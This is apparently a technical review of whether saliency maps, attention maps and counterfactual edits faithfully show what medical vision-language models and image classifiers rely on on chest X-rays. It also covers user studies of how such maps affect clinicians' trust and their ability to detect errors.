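Edits leave traces that commercial models can detect. Gemini-4-argon reported 32.8 per cent of lesions erased with LaMa as still present, but only 8.8 per cent of those erased with TELEA, an older program that leaves smooth patches. Gurram attributes the drop to the model recognizing the patches as edits. Models can also learn to treat any edit as a sign that the lesion has gone. A version of Gurram's model trained on erasures without control edits reported 43.2 per cent of intact lesions as absent after a TELEA edit elsewhere in the image. Training on control edits as well reduced this to 23.2 per cent.

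A control edit cancels these effects only if the model responds similarly to both edits, and a model might be more sensitive to an edit at the lesion's expected location. Gurram therefore also edited a ring around the lesion, starting two pixels from its border. With LaMa edits, an early version of Gurram's model missed 7.7 per cent of intact lesions after the ring edit and 4.2 per cent after an edit further away, a difference that could be due to chance.

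**Altered images are unnatural.** Lotfinia and colleagues accept that their systems may have reacted to the black rectangle itself, as in any occlusion test. The result would then describe how the model behaves on strange images, while a hospital needs to know how it behaves on ordinary ones. This objection applies most to noise and black boxes and least to swaps, where both X-rays are real. But a swap also changes everything else about the patient, which makes the test less specific.

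**Occlusion tests can miss a model's dependence on a region if other regions supply the same evidence.** The audit shares this weakness because it blacked out one box at a time, even when radiologists had marked several for the same finding. When only single-box cases are counted, Gemma-4-26B's rate of changed answers rises from 29.8 to 37.6 per cent, as expected if the remaining boxes had supported some of its answers. But Qwen3-VL-32B's rate falls from 17.5 to 13.3 per cent, so redundancy is not the whole explanation. Measuring the margin helps, because it can fall when one of two sources is hidden. Hiding all the marked regions together would be better still.

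**Many fields lack the masks and editors these tests require.** Running the tests is cheap (Gurram's main test of all nine commercial models cost 132 dollars), but the expert outlines and the physicians who check the erasures are expensive. Some evidence is also hard to erase. Gurram left out lesions that covered more than a fifth of the image, and on X-rays of covid-19, which can cloud large areas of the lungs, even MedScope-4B's gap was only 0.05.

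The enlarged heart is a hard case for the same reason. A program that fills a hole with surrounding tissue can remove a nodule, but it cannot turn a large heart into a normal one. The developer would need an editing program that redraws the heart's border and the lung beside it, and a radiologist to confirm that the result looks like a normal heart. Without such a program, the practical options are a swap, which needs only labels, or an occlusion test, which needs a region to cover. A saliency map could suggest that region if the regions it highlights tend to be the ones that change the answer.

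## Do the highlighted regions match the regions that change the answer?

If researchers know which part of an image an answer depends on, they can check whether a map highlights that part. Xiong and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in May 2026, as did Sadanandan and Behzadan in July, and most maps did badly in both audits. But the audits used different references for what the answer depended on, and the July reference is one of the methods that did badly in May.

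### Attention against occlusion

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared attention maps with occlusion tests for five models. They tested MedGemma-4B and two versions of it that they had fine-tuned to answer consistently when a question is reworded. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, and LLaVA-RAD-7B, a radiology model.

The questions asked whether a finding was present in X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. For 637 of them, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. For each X-ray, the attention map showed how strongly the last text token attended to each image token. The reference was an occlusion map, made by greying out one square of a 16 by 16 grid at a time. (Qwen3-VL-8B had an 8 by 8 grid to save memory.)

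They then ranked the squares by attention and by effect on the margin and computed Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last two columns show how much of each map fell inside the radiologist's box:

| Model | Correlation | Occlusion effect in box (%) | Attention in box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8 | 8.7 |
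| MedGemma, tuned in 5 layers | −0.050 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| MedGemma, tuned in all 34 layers | −0.168 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-RAD-7B | +0.137 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, squares that received more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less. The 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude zero, but the correlations are small.

Rank correlation is also a harsh test here. Most of the 256 squares probably have little effect on the answer, so their order is largely noise. A map that ranked the right six squares at the top and the other 250 at random would score only about 0.07. A map can therefore score near zero and still be useful, although a negative score is no evidence that it got even six squares right.

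The last two columns are easier to interpret. MedGemma depended on the marked region more than its attention suggested. Qwen3-VL put a fifth of its attention inside the box, but only 3 per cent of the occlusion effect was there. Someone who judged the models by their attention maps would underestimate how much MedGemma depended on the marked region and overestimate how much Qwen3-VL did.

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer with and without the X-ray 99.1 per cent of the time. Its attention agrees weakly with shifts in the margin that rarely change the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan count this as a failure because they require a model to use the image and to have attention that tracks the effect, and LLaVA-RAD mainly fails the first requirement.

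They also tried five other methods on the MedGemma models, this time comparing each map with the size of the margin shift in either direction. Attention rollout (which multiplies attention matrices through the layers), gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients all had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28. Winsor-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had a correlation close to zero.

The remaining method, RISE, had a correlation of about 0.01, which raises the question of whether the occlusion maps are a reliable reference. RISE hides many random parts of an image at once and scores each part by how the output changes, so it measures much the same thing as the occlusion maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond to random masking, which leaves RISE's maps almost uniform. But if hiding many squares hardly affects the answer, hiding one may not affect it much either.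 Part of each occlusion ranking may therefore be noise, though not all of it, since pure noise would not give correlations reliably below zero.

### The classifier controls

A bad score could also mean that the test is faulty. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore included two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, with Grad-CAM maps. They used 643 cases from CheXlocalize, a collection in which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding pixel by pixel, and three measures:

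- the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point of the map is inside the outline
- the share of the map's total value inside the outline
- pixel average precision, which measures how well the map ranks pixels inside the outline above the others

For each measure, they also computed the gap between the score with the true outline and the score after shuffling.

No map of a vision-language model had more than 22 per cent of its value inside the outline, but this figure depends on how large the findings are. For one version of MedGemma, about 19 per cent of the attention was inside the true outlines and about 13 per cent inside the shuffled ones, so the map did carry some information about location. The original MedGemma's attention did not carry such information on PadChest, where it covered the true boxes less well (0.037) than boxes shifted to the side (0.042) or placed far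 away (0.052).

Sadanandan and Behzadan's figures do not fully support their statement that both classifiers had larger gaps than the vision-language models. If correct, the statement would show that the measures work and the models' maps are at fault. One classifier had a pointing-game gap of 12.5 points, compared with 17.1 for gradient-weighted attention on a version of MedGemma. The same classifier's gap in pixel average precision was 0.074, compared with 0.107 for a MedGemma attention map. Only 20.9 per cent of its map was inside the outlines, below the 22 per cent that they treat as a sign of failure.

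An insertion test gave a similarly unclear result. DenseNet121's map beat a random one by 0.024, while the gaps for the vision-language models were at most 0.024 in either direction. DenseNet121's gap was statistically reliable, but too small to clearly separate it from the vision-language models.

The controls therefore don't show that these models' maps locate findings worse than a classifier's maps do. The reported occlusion correlations also cover only the vision-language models, so nobody knows what correlation a good map would have reached on that test.

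### A second set of X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the comparison with 300 questions per model from VinDr-CXR, another public collection with radiologists' boxes. This time the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, at 0.061, 0.061 and 0.053. Together, the two results suggest that attention has no dependable relation to the regions that change the answer, rather than that it systematically avoids them. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the change of sign as a reason not to rely on attention. As with PadChest, the boxes contained a smaller share of the attention (7.5 to 10.5 per cent) than of the occlusion effect (10.0 to 13.3 per cent).

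The choice of X-rays also affected the results for CheXagent-2-3b, a vision-language model that specializes in chest X-rays. The model doesn't expose the attention needed for a map, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the radiologist's box and a random region of the same size, and compared the effects on the margin. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, indistinguishable from zero. On VinDr-CXR it was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blur. They suggest that the model uses the marked region when the annotations follow a familiar style. This experiment didn't test a map, but it shows that even a direct test of whether a model uses the marked evidence can depend on who drew the boxes.

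### Keeping only the cases where the box matters

Some answers in the July audit come mainly from the wording of the question, and a map cannot show which image region drove an answer if none did. Xiong and colleagues removed such cases to build their benchmark, MedGround-Bench.

They started with 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" from three collections: ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. Each question concerned a finding that had a box on the X-ray. For each of six open models, they kept a question only if it passed three filters:

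1. The model answers correctly on the original X-ray.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, redraws the inside of the box without the finding.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit redraws everything outside the box, once with an instruction to remove the finding and once with an instruction to remove any abnormality.

When the models answered directly, about 5 per cent of the model-question combinations passed (1,880 of 37,020). The rate ranged from 1.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VinDr-CXR to 19.9 per cent for MedGemma-4B on ImaGenome. Gemma3-4B answered 85 per cent of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3 per cent passed all the filters. The models may still have used the finding in some of the rejected answers, because RadEdit can leave traces of disease inside the box or alter the rest of the chest image.

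The filters make the benchmark a cleaner test of maps than the July audit, but they also limit it to a small and unusual set of answers. More than half of the retained cases come from two MedGemma models, so the averages mostly reflect those two models.

### Eleven methods and a box around everything

Xiong and colleagues compared 11 existing methods with MedFocus, their own method, which hides named anatomical regions. They scored each map by IoU (intersection over union), the area shared by the highlighted region and the reference box divided by the total area that the two cover. To turn saliency maps into boxes, they kept the hottest tenth of the non-zero values and drew a box around each connected patch. The scores are percentages averaged over the six models:

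| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| Model names region, MedSAM outlines it | 37.62 | 8.33 | 21.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 8.53 | 20.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.54 | 7.40 | 18.28 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| RISE | 19.17 | 10.14 | 16.80 |
| Single attention head | 15.87 | 6.93 | 14.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 9.38 | 13.06 |
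| Model writes box coordinates | 8.24 | 2.45 | 7.55 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.67 | 1.93 | 4.12 |
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 0.70 | 2.77 |
| MedFocus | 54.28 | 14.86 | 33.02 |

Gradient-weighted attention had a recall of 99.9 per cent on ImaGenome, meaning that its boxes contained practically all the marked evidence. The simplest way to achieve this is to highlight nearly the whole image. The IoU is then just the reference box's share of the image. So although an IoU of 39.24 makes the method look like the best of the existing ones, that score reflects the large size of the evidence boxes and almost nothing about the model.

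A box around the entire X-ray is a useful baseline because anyone can draw one. Grad-CAM scores below that baseline on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, and less than one point above it on VinDr-CXR.

Keeping only the hottest tenth of each map could put methods at a disadvantage when the evidence is large, so Xiong and colleagues used 144 separate questions to choose the best cut-off for three of them. Over all three collections, this raised the single attention head from 14.0 to 25.3, integrated gradients from 13.2 to 26.4 and occlusion from 20.4 to 25.8. The three tuned maps therefore matched the evidence about as well as gradient-weighted attention's boxes, which cover nearly the whole image and score 26.3 when weighted by the number of cases. MedFocus matched it better, with a score of 37.9.

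The same method can also give different results for different models. For Lingshu-7B, which Xiong and colleagues tested separately, Grad-CAM's recall on ImaGenome was 11 per cent, compared with an average of 81 per cent for the other six models. Grad-CAM's maps missed most of the evidence for Lingshu-7B and were too broad for the other models.

### How much MedFocus's lead proves

MedFocus has the highest IoU on all three collections, which supports the view that better-designed maps can track the evidence. Its score falls from 54.28 on ImaGenome to 14.86 on VinDr-CXR, but much of the fall is due to smaller reference boxes. MedFocus scores almost twice as high as the near-whole-image baseline on VinDr-CXR, compared with 1.4 times as high on ImaGenome.

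The VinDr-CXR result is still poor in absolute terms. Only 16 per cent of the area that MedFocus highlighted was inside the reference boxes, compared with 22 per cent for plain occlusion, which uses no anatomy and reached an IoU of 13.62. MedFocus has little advantage when the finding is much smaller than the regions on its list.

Xiong and colleagues built both the benchmark and the winning method, MedFocus. They didn't use MedFocus to select the cases, and no method had access to the reference boxes or the edited images. But MedFocus chooses from 11 anatomical regions that ImaGenome defines, so on that collection its possible answers resemble the reference boxes. It also measures a region's importance by removing it, and the benchmark uses the same test to define evidence. MedFocus leads by ten points on PadChest-GR too, so the match with ImaGenome probably doesn't explain its whole advantage.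 A replication by researchers with no method of their own in the comparison would be more convincing.

The benchmark provides little evidence about enlarged hearts, since only 35 of the retained ImaGenome cases had an annotation that included the heart. MedFocus scored 45 on these cases, occlusion 39 and Grad-CAM 23. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may exclude answers that depend on the cardiothoracic ratio. A model that correctly compares the size of the heart with that of the chest could change its answer when RadEdit redraws the chest, and so fail the third filter.

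### Why the reference maps disagree

The July audit uses occlusion as the ground truth for what an answer depends on. On two of the three collections in MedGround-Bench, occlusion matches the verified boxes less well than a box around the whole image does. Both audits can be right, because which regions change the answer depends on how researchers alter them.

The size of the hidden region matters most when the evidence is spread out. Suppose pneumonia covers 20 squares of the grid and the answer changes only if at least half of them disappear. Covering one square at a time then does not change the answer, but redrawing the whole area does. The occlusion maps in the July audit hid 1/256 of the image at a time, and those in MedGround-Bench hid about 1/784. The edit that defined the MedGround-Bench reference removed the whole finding at once.

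*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) limits its deletion tests to small parts of the image, because with large masks the unnatural input or a levelled-off score can dominate the result. On one set of photographs, Gong and colleagues' saliency map led the next best method by 5.5 points when they deleted 5 per cent of the pixels and by 2.6 points when they deleted 30 per cent.

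The fill used to cover a region can also create evidence. On an X-ray, a grey square in a dark lung may look like an opacity, and a black square over the edge of the heart may look like lung. The July audit used grey, MedFocus uses black, and the MedGround-Bench filters use redrawn tissue. Replacing the black boxes with redrawn tissue lowered MedFocus's average IoU from 37.9 to 32.3.

Researchers also have to decide how to rank a region when hiding it strengthens the answer. Suppose covering a square over the heart lowers the margin for "yes" by 1.0, covering a square of lung raises it by 0.8, and covering any other square has no effect. The lung square ranks last if the reference keeps the signs, but second if it uses only the size of the change. For the original MedGemma, the correlation between attention and occlusion was −0.098 with signs and −0.263 by size alone. Comparing by size is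 arguably fairer because attention weights have no sign, but it showed worse agreement.

A reference box can correctly mark a finding without matching the region the model used. If the model relies only on the lower half of a box, a map that marks exactly that half gets an IoU of 50 per cent. This may partly explain occlusion's result on ImaGenome, where 60 per cent of the highlighted area was inside the boxes but only 37 per cent of the evidence was covered. The filters in MedGround-Bench establish that the boxed content was necessary for the answer, but not that the model used all of it or nothing else. The overlap tests in the July audit don't establish that the boxed content was necessary, so they would give a low score to a map that correctly showed the model relying on a pacemaker outside the box.

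These differences make the shared result more believable. Attention and gradient maps did badly whether the reference was a grid of grey squares or a set of verified boxes, so on chest X-rays neither kind of map reliably shows what an answer depends on. The evidence that hiding whole anatomical regions solves the problem comes from one research group and one benchmark.

### Beyond chest X-rays

Xiong and colleagues chose chest X-rays because they found no other type of medical image with both expert annotations and a public editor that can alter a single region. There is no equivalent of MedGround-Bench for CT, MRI or ultrasound.

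Attention seems to match the relevant region less well on medical images in general than on everyday photographs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, tested eight medical models on about 28,000 questions drawn from more than 40 medical segmentation datasets, and on questions about photographs generated in the same way. All eight models, and the general-purpose model LLaVA-1.5, had attention that matched the marked regions less closely on the medical images. But Liu and colleagues measured only overlap, not whether the marked regions affected the answers. They note that testing this by changing the images would have been too resource-intensive at that scale.

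The deletion test in *AnswerMap* did change the images, and it included attention and gradient maps. The table shows how many of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers changed, for questions about text in photographs and questions about objects:

| Region covered | Text (% changed) | Objects (% changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
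| Gradient-based relevance | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |

Attention also does little better than chance on photographs, and no better than chance on questions about objects. Gradient-based relevance, the method of Chefer and colleagues, finds regions that change about four times as many answers as random regions do on both sets. The chest X-ray results for attention therefore seem to extend to photographs, but those for gradient methods may not.

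The task may be part of the reason, because a word on a sign occupies one small area and usually cannot be read from anywhere else, whereas lung disease can affect large areas of both lungs. The fill also mattered less on these photographs. Using blur instead of grey changed the text results by less than one percentage point for nearly every method.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers still lack a set of answers for which they know what the model used before they look at any map. One way to get it is to train two versions of the same vision-language model to answer "Is the heart enlarged?" The first learns from X-rays on which only the heart's width predicts the label, and the second from X-rays with a small marker added in the corner whenever the heart is enlarged. On a test X-ray with both a large heart and a marker, both versions should answer "yes".

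The researchers would confirm the difference by shrinking the heart, removing the marker and making control edits of the same size. They would then draw every kind of map for both versions. A faithful map should highlight the heart for one version and the marker for the other. Hasić and colleagues ran a similar test with planted markers, but they used a classifier and only one ordinary saliency method.

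This would also provide a benchmark that the occlusion correlations lack: the score of a map known to be right. Other useful comparisons would be a random map, a box around the whole image and a fixed blob where the heart usually appears.

Planted markers are easier to find than natural evidence, so the experiment would also need ordinary models and real findings. Colonoscopy would suit this, because the physicians in Gurram's study reported polyps in the erased images about as rarely as in healthy ones. For each image, the researchers could compare the map's value at the polyp with the drop in the margin after erasing it, and do the same for equal edits elsewhere. They should include images where the erasure changes nothing, since a map that highlights the polyp just as strongly there cannot be used to tell whether the model relied on it. Methods such as MedFocus also work by removing regions,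 so they should be tested with an editing program and region sizes that their developers did not use to design or tune them.

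## Do people judge a model better when they see its maps?

Even a faithful map is of little use if people misread it, and a rough one might help people who know its faults. To find out, researchers have shown people a model's outputs with different maps, or with none, and measured their judgments. Papers on these experiments often merge three outcomes:

- trust, meaning how far people believe a model or prefer to use it
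- accuracy when the model is right
- detection of errors when the model is wrong

A map can raise people's trust in a model without helping them detect its errors, so a study that only asks people whether they trust the model provides little evidence about whether maps work for inspection.

### Why maps persuade

A highlight on an image resembles a record of someone's gaze. The University of Michigan, in a news account of a study with clinicians, describes the heatmaps as "showing where the AI model was looking". A doctor who looks at a heart is usually assessing it, so viewers may assume the model was doing the same. This explanation is conjecture, but researchers could test it by showing two groups the same map, labeled "where the model looked" for one and "squares with a high gradient" for the other.

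Viewers may also take a map as confirmation of what they already believe. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) showed crowd workers one prediction at a time with its explanation and asked how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, people accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. With photographs of everyday objects, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent.

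Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the experiment had no group without maps, so some of it may be a general habit of agreeing. The workers also didn't see the name of the predicted class, so they couldn't check whether the highlight fell on the object they expected. Their confidence was almost unrelated to how well the map located the object. The result supports the claim that people tend to believe a prediction that comes with a map, but it doesn't show that a highlight in the expected place persuades them.

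Another of their experiments fits that idea a little better. People were asked to choose the correct prediction from four, using only the maps. When they also saw the name of the true class, their accuracy with Grad-CAM fell from 51.2 to 49.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name may lead people to prefer the map that covers the named object most neatly. But a two-point difference between groups of 50 people could easily be due to chance.

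A map shows only a location, so viewers may supply the missing reasoning themselves, as Canepa and colleagues seem to have done with the highlighted spine. How often viewers do this is unknown.

Finally, readers usually see maps that someone has chosen. Kim and colleagues observe that papers often argue for a method with a few examples, and a single photograph of a terrier gave Wall and colleagues enough possible maps to choose from. None of these studies measured how much selecting the maps raises readers' trust.

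### Trust

People like having maps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for clarity and trust. A survey like this cannot show whether the model deserved that trust.

Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. Averaged over Grad-CAM and three other methods, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as naming birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. They therefore valued explanations more for high-risk uses, even though the same experiments gave little sign that explanations helped them find errors. After learning their scores, participants rated their own understanding slightly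 lower, at 3.5 instead of 3.8 on a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good".

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether maps lead people to trust the better of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and the less reliable AlexNet. They used only images that both had classified correctly, so people could not judge the classifiers by their answers. Crowd workers saw a map from each and rated which classifier was more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation maps.

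Both scores favour the right classifier, which is the best evidence here that maps can help people trust the right model. The score for Guided Backpropagation is also a reason for caution, because Adebayo and colleagues later found that its maps barely depend on a network's learned weights. The workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked cleaner. Judging by appearance would have worked for these two networks, but it would not help anyone choose between two models with the same architecture when only one relies on a shortcut.

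In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians advice on chest X-rays from a simulated AI assistant. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 132 of them were radiologists, and each physician read eight cases. The advice came with either a local explanation, which concerns the case at hand, or a global one, which describes how the system works in general. The type of explanation affected the physicians' diagnoses and their trust in the advice even when they were unaware of it, so asking physicians whether a map influenced them is a poor way to find out. The study compared two types of explanation, so it can't show what a map adds to advice with no explanation.

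### Right answers and wrong answers

A map can help people judge an answer only if they can tell which answer it belongs to. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs each containing two kinds of object, drew a map for one of them, and asked workers which one it showed. The workers were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation. Adding Grad-CAM clearly helped, but guessing between the two options would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

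Kim and colleagues made the task harder and separated right predictions from wrong ones. They showed people four possible classes for an image, each with its own Grad-CAM map and no name. One group of questions asked which class was correct, and another asked which class the model had chosen. Guessing would give 25 per cent:

| Images | Question | Model right (%) | Model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
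| Birds | Which class is correct? | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| Birds | Which class did the model choose? | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| Everyday objects | Which class is correct? | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Everyday objects | Which class did the model choose? | 48.0 | 35.6 |

When the model misclassified a bird, people identified the class it had chosen about twice as often as chance, but they identified the correct class at about the chance rate. The maps helped them identify the model's choice but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was right. An average over all the images would have hidden this, because people who accept the model's answer score well whenever the model does.

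*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. That objection mostly concerns methods that compare an image with stored examples, and it is weaker against a choice between four options. The participants were also crowd workers who knew little about birds or machine learning, which is a more serious limit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to test experts doing their own work.

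In one study described in the systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent with the map added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and it could partly reflect practice because the map always came last. The study was one of only eight, 15.7 per cent of those in the review, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

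### Clinicians and a biased model

The strongest evidence on models that are wrong comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was to be the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0 per cent on two cases without AI.

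They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap for each prediction. The table shows how accuracy differed from 73.0 per cent, in percentage points:

| Clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

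With the standard model, the heatmap group gained 1.5 points more, but the confidence intervals of the two gains overlap heavily. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the biased model's harm. That is a fair summary, but the interval is so wide that the heatmaps may have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage.

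The result is more worrying because these maps should have helped. An odd map is stronger evidence about a model than a sensible one, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have ignored the prediction and relied on their own judgment, which was right 73 per cent of the time. Clinicians shown the biased models' predictions and maps were right only about 64 per cent of the time.

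Part of the reason may be that a patch of colour over a bone doesn't convey "low bone density". A clinician would have to guess which property of the bone mattered, or might take the highlight for an imprecise mark on the lung behind it. This is conjecture. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which cannot distinguish clinicians who overlooked the odd highlight from those who noticed it and followed the prediction anyway. Better training might help with either problem, but each would need different training.

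The study is stronger evidence against using maps as a safeguard in the clinic than against using them for debugging, because the clinicians had to diagnose one patient after another and could not edit the image to test a suspicion.

### Learning how a model behaves

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the developer's task by testing whether maps help people learn a model's behaviour well enough to predict its output for new images. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images and the model's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its output for seven new images shown without maps. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of about 720 who passed their checks, with roughly 30 people for each kind of map in each task.

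The tasks used three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves and relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that even a careful amateur would struggle to tell apart. The last distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and was often wrong. In the husky and fox tasks, half the images were ones the classifier had misclassified, so people could not do well by naming the animal themselves.

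The table gives people's accuracy after seeing each kind of map, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference:

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
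| Fake map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round of Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's output 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for people who had seen none. This is good experimental evidence for using the maps for inspection, because a background shortcut is the kind of flaw a developer hopes to find. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier reported that explanations helped people detect a similar bias, but they asked whether people trusted the model rather than measuring whether people could predict its output.

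The fake map marked visually striking parts of the image without using the classifier. It controls for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results for the huskies and foxes fit that conclusion, but the fake map did no harm with the leaves.

No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because the highlighted regions of the two species look similar. They measured the regions' visual similarity and found that the more alike the regions were, the less the maps helped. Snow and a wolf's face look different, so a viewer can identify the cue from its location. The ears of the two fox species look much the same, so the viewer also needs to know which feature of the ear mattered.

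If a model uses the heart to answer "Is the heart enlarged?", the question resembles the fox task more than the husky task, because a map would highlight the same organ in healthy and sick patients. If the model relies on an "R" in the corner of the film, the question resembles the husky task, and a map that marks the corner should help people judge the model. These predictions are based on results from photographs, and nobody has tested them on X-rays.

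Colin and colleagues also found that a map's score on a deletion test, a common measure of faithfulness, did not predict how much the map helped people. Some of the least helpful methods had the best scores. This suggests that more faithful maps won't automatically lead to better judgments, though the deletion test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness still matters, because a map that misrepresents the model can help people only by luck.

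### Showing people changed images

Counterfactual edits can also serve as explanations. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, tested them with a classifier that decides from a street photograph whether a car can turn right. They had deliberately trained it with a flaw that let cars on the left side of the road affect its decision too. Volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 images and the classifier's decisions. One group of 20 also saw an edited version of each image, which their method had generated to change the decision.

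Everyone then predicted the decision for 12 new images without seeing any explanation. The group that had seen the edits was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for the other 20 people. Zemni and colleagues then asked whether participants had noticed any problem or unexpected behaviour. Thirteen people who had seen the edits (65 per cent) detected the planted bias, mentioning the left side, and nobody in the other group did.

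The effect is large enough to be convincing even with 20 people per group, but the study doesn't show that edits work better than maps, because the comparison group saw no explanations at all. A good saliency map might also have highlighted the cars on the left. The researchers measured understanding only roughly, by counting participants who used the word "left" in their answers. They also asked participants directly about problems, a prompt that a busy clinician would not have.

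*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) is less encouraging. In its main study, 240 people tried to identify which features a classifier relied on. Some saw counterfactual images, others saw concepts that an algorithm had discovered, and a comparison group saw only sample images sorted by the classifier's score. Neither kind of explanation beat the sorted images overall, although counterfactuals helped people identify some features more accurately.

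The different comparison groups may explain much of the disagreement. People who see images sorted by score can find a pattern without any explanation method, but the volunteers in the driving study saw only yes-or-no decisions. A developer who has a model's scores should probably begin by sorting the images, since this takes very little effort. A map or edit would then be useful only if it revealed something that the sorted images do not.

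The systematic review describes a randomized experiment with 118 people that compared edits with maps directly. Counterfactual explanations, the edits, did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction than two saliency methods, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. But the participants were not experts, and trust and satisfaction don't show whether people can catch a wrong answer.

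### Generated answers

None of these experiments tested whether maps help people judge a vision-language model's written answers. Gong and colleagues' small user study came closest, but it measured only plausibility. Written answers add difficulties because they can contain several claims, each with its own map, and fluent text may persuade people on its own.

Research on written explanations suggests that the format could matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists received explanations from a large language model. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and the most appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a format radiologists know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A familiar format may make people less careful, and the same could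 happen with heatmaps if clinicians come to see them every day.

### Article 14 and over-reliance

This question matters legally because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to disregard or override that output.

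Article 14 doesn't prescribe saliency maps or any other method. A map could count as an interpretation tool, but if it makes people more willing to accept wrong answers, it works against the aim of limiting over-reliance. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians had a map and could override the model, but a biased model still reduced their accuracy. A provider who cites a heatmap as proof of effective oversight would therefore need evidence that people catch more errors when they use it.

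### A study that could settle the point

The planted-marker experiment would supply two models for such a study, one that relies on the heart's width and one that relies on a marker in the corner. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians and developers to see one of the following:

- the model's answers alone
- the answers with their real maps
- the answers with maps taken from other patients
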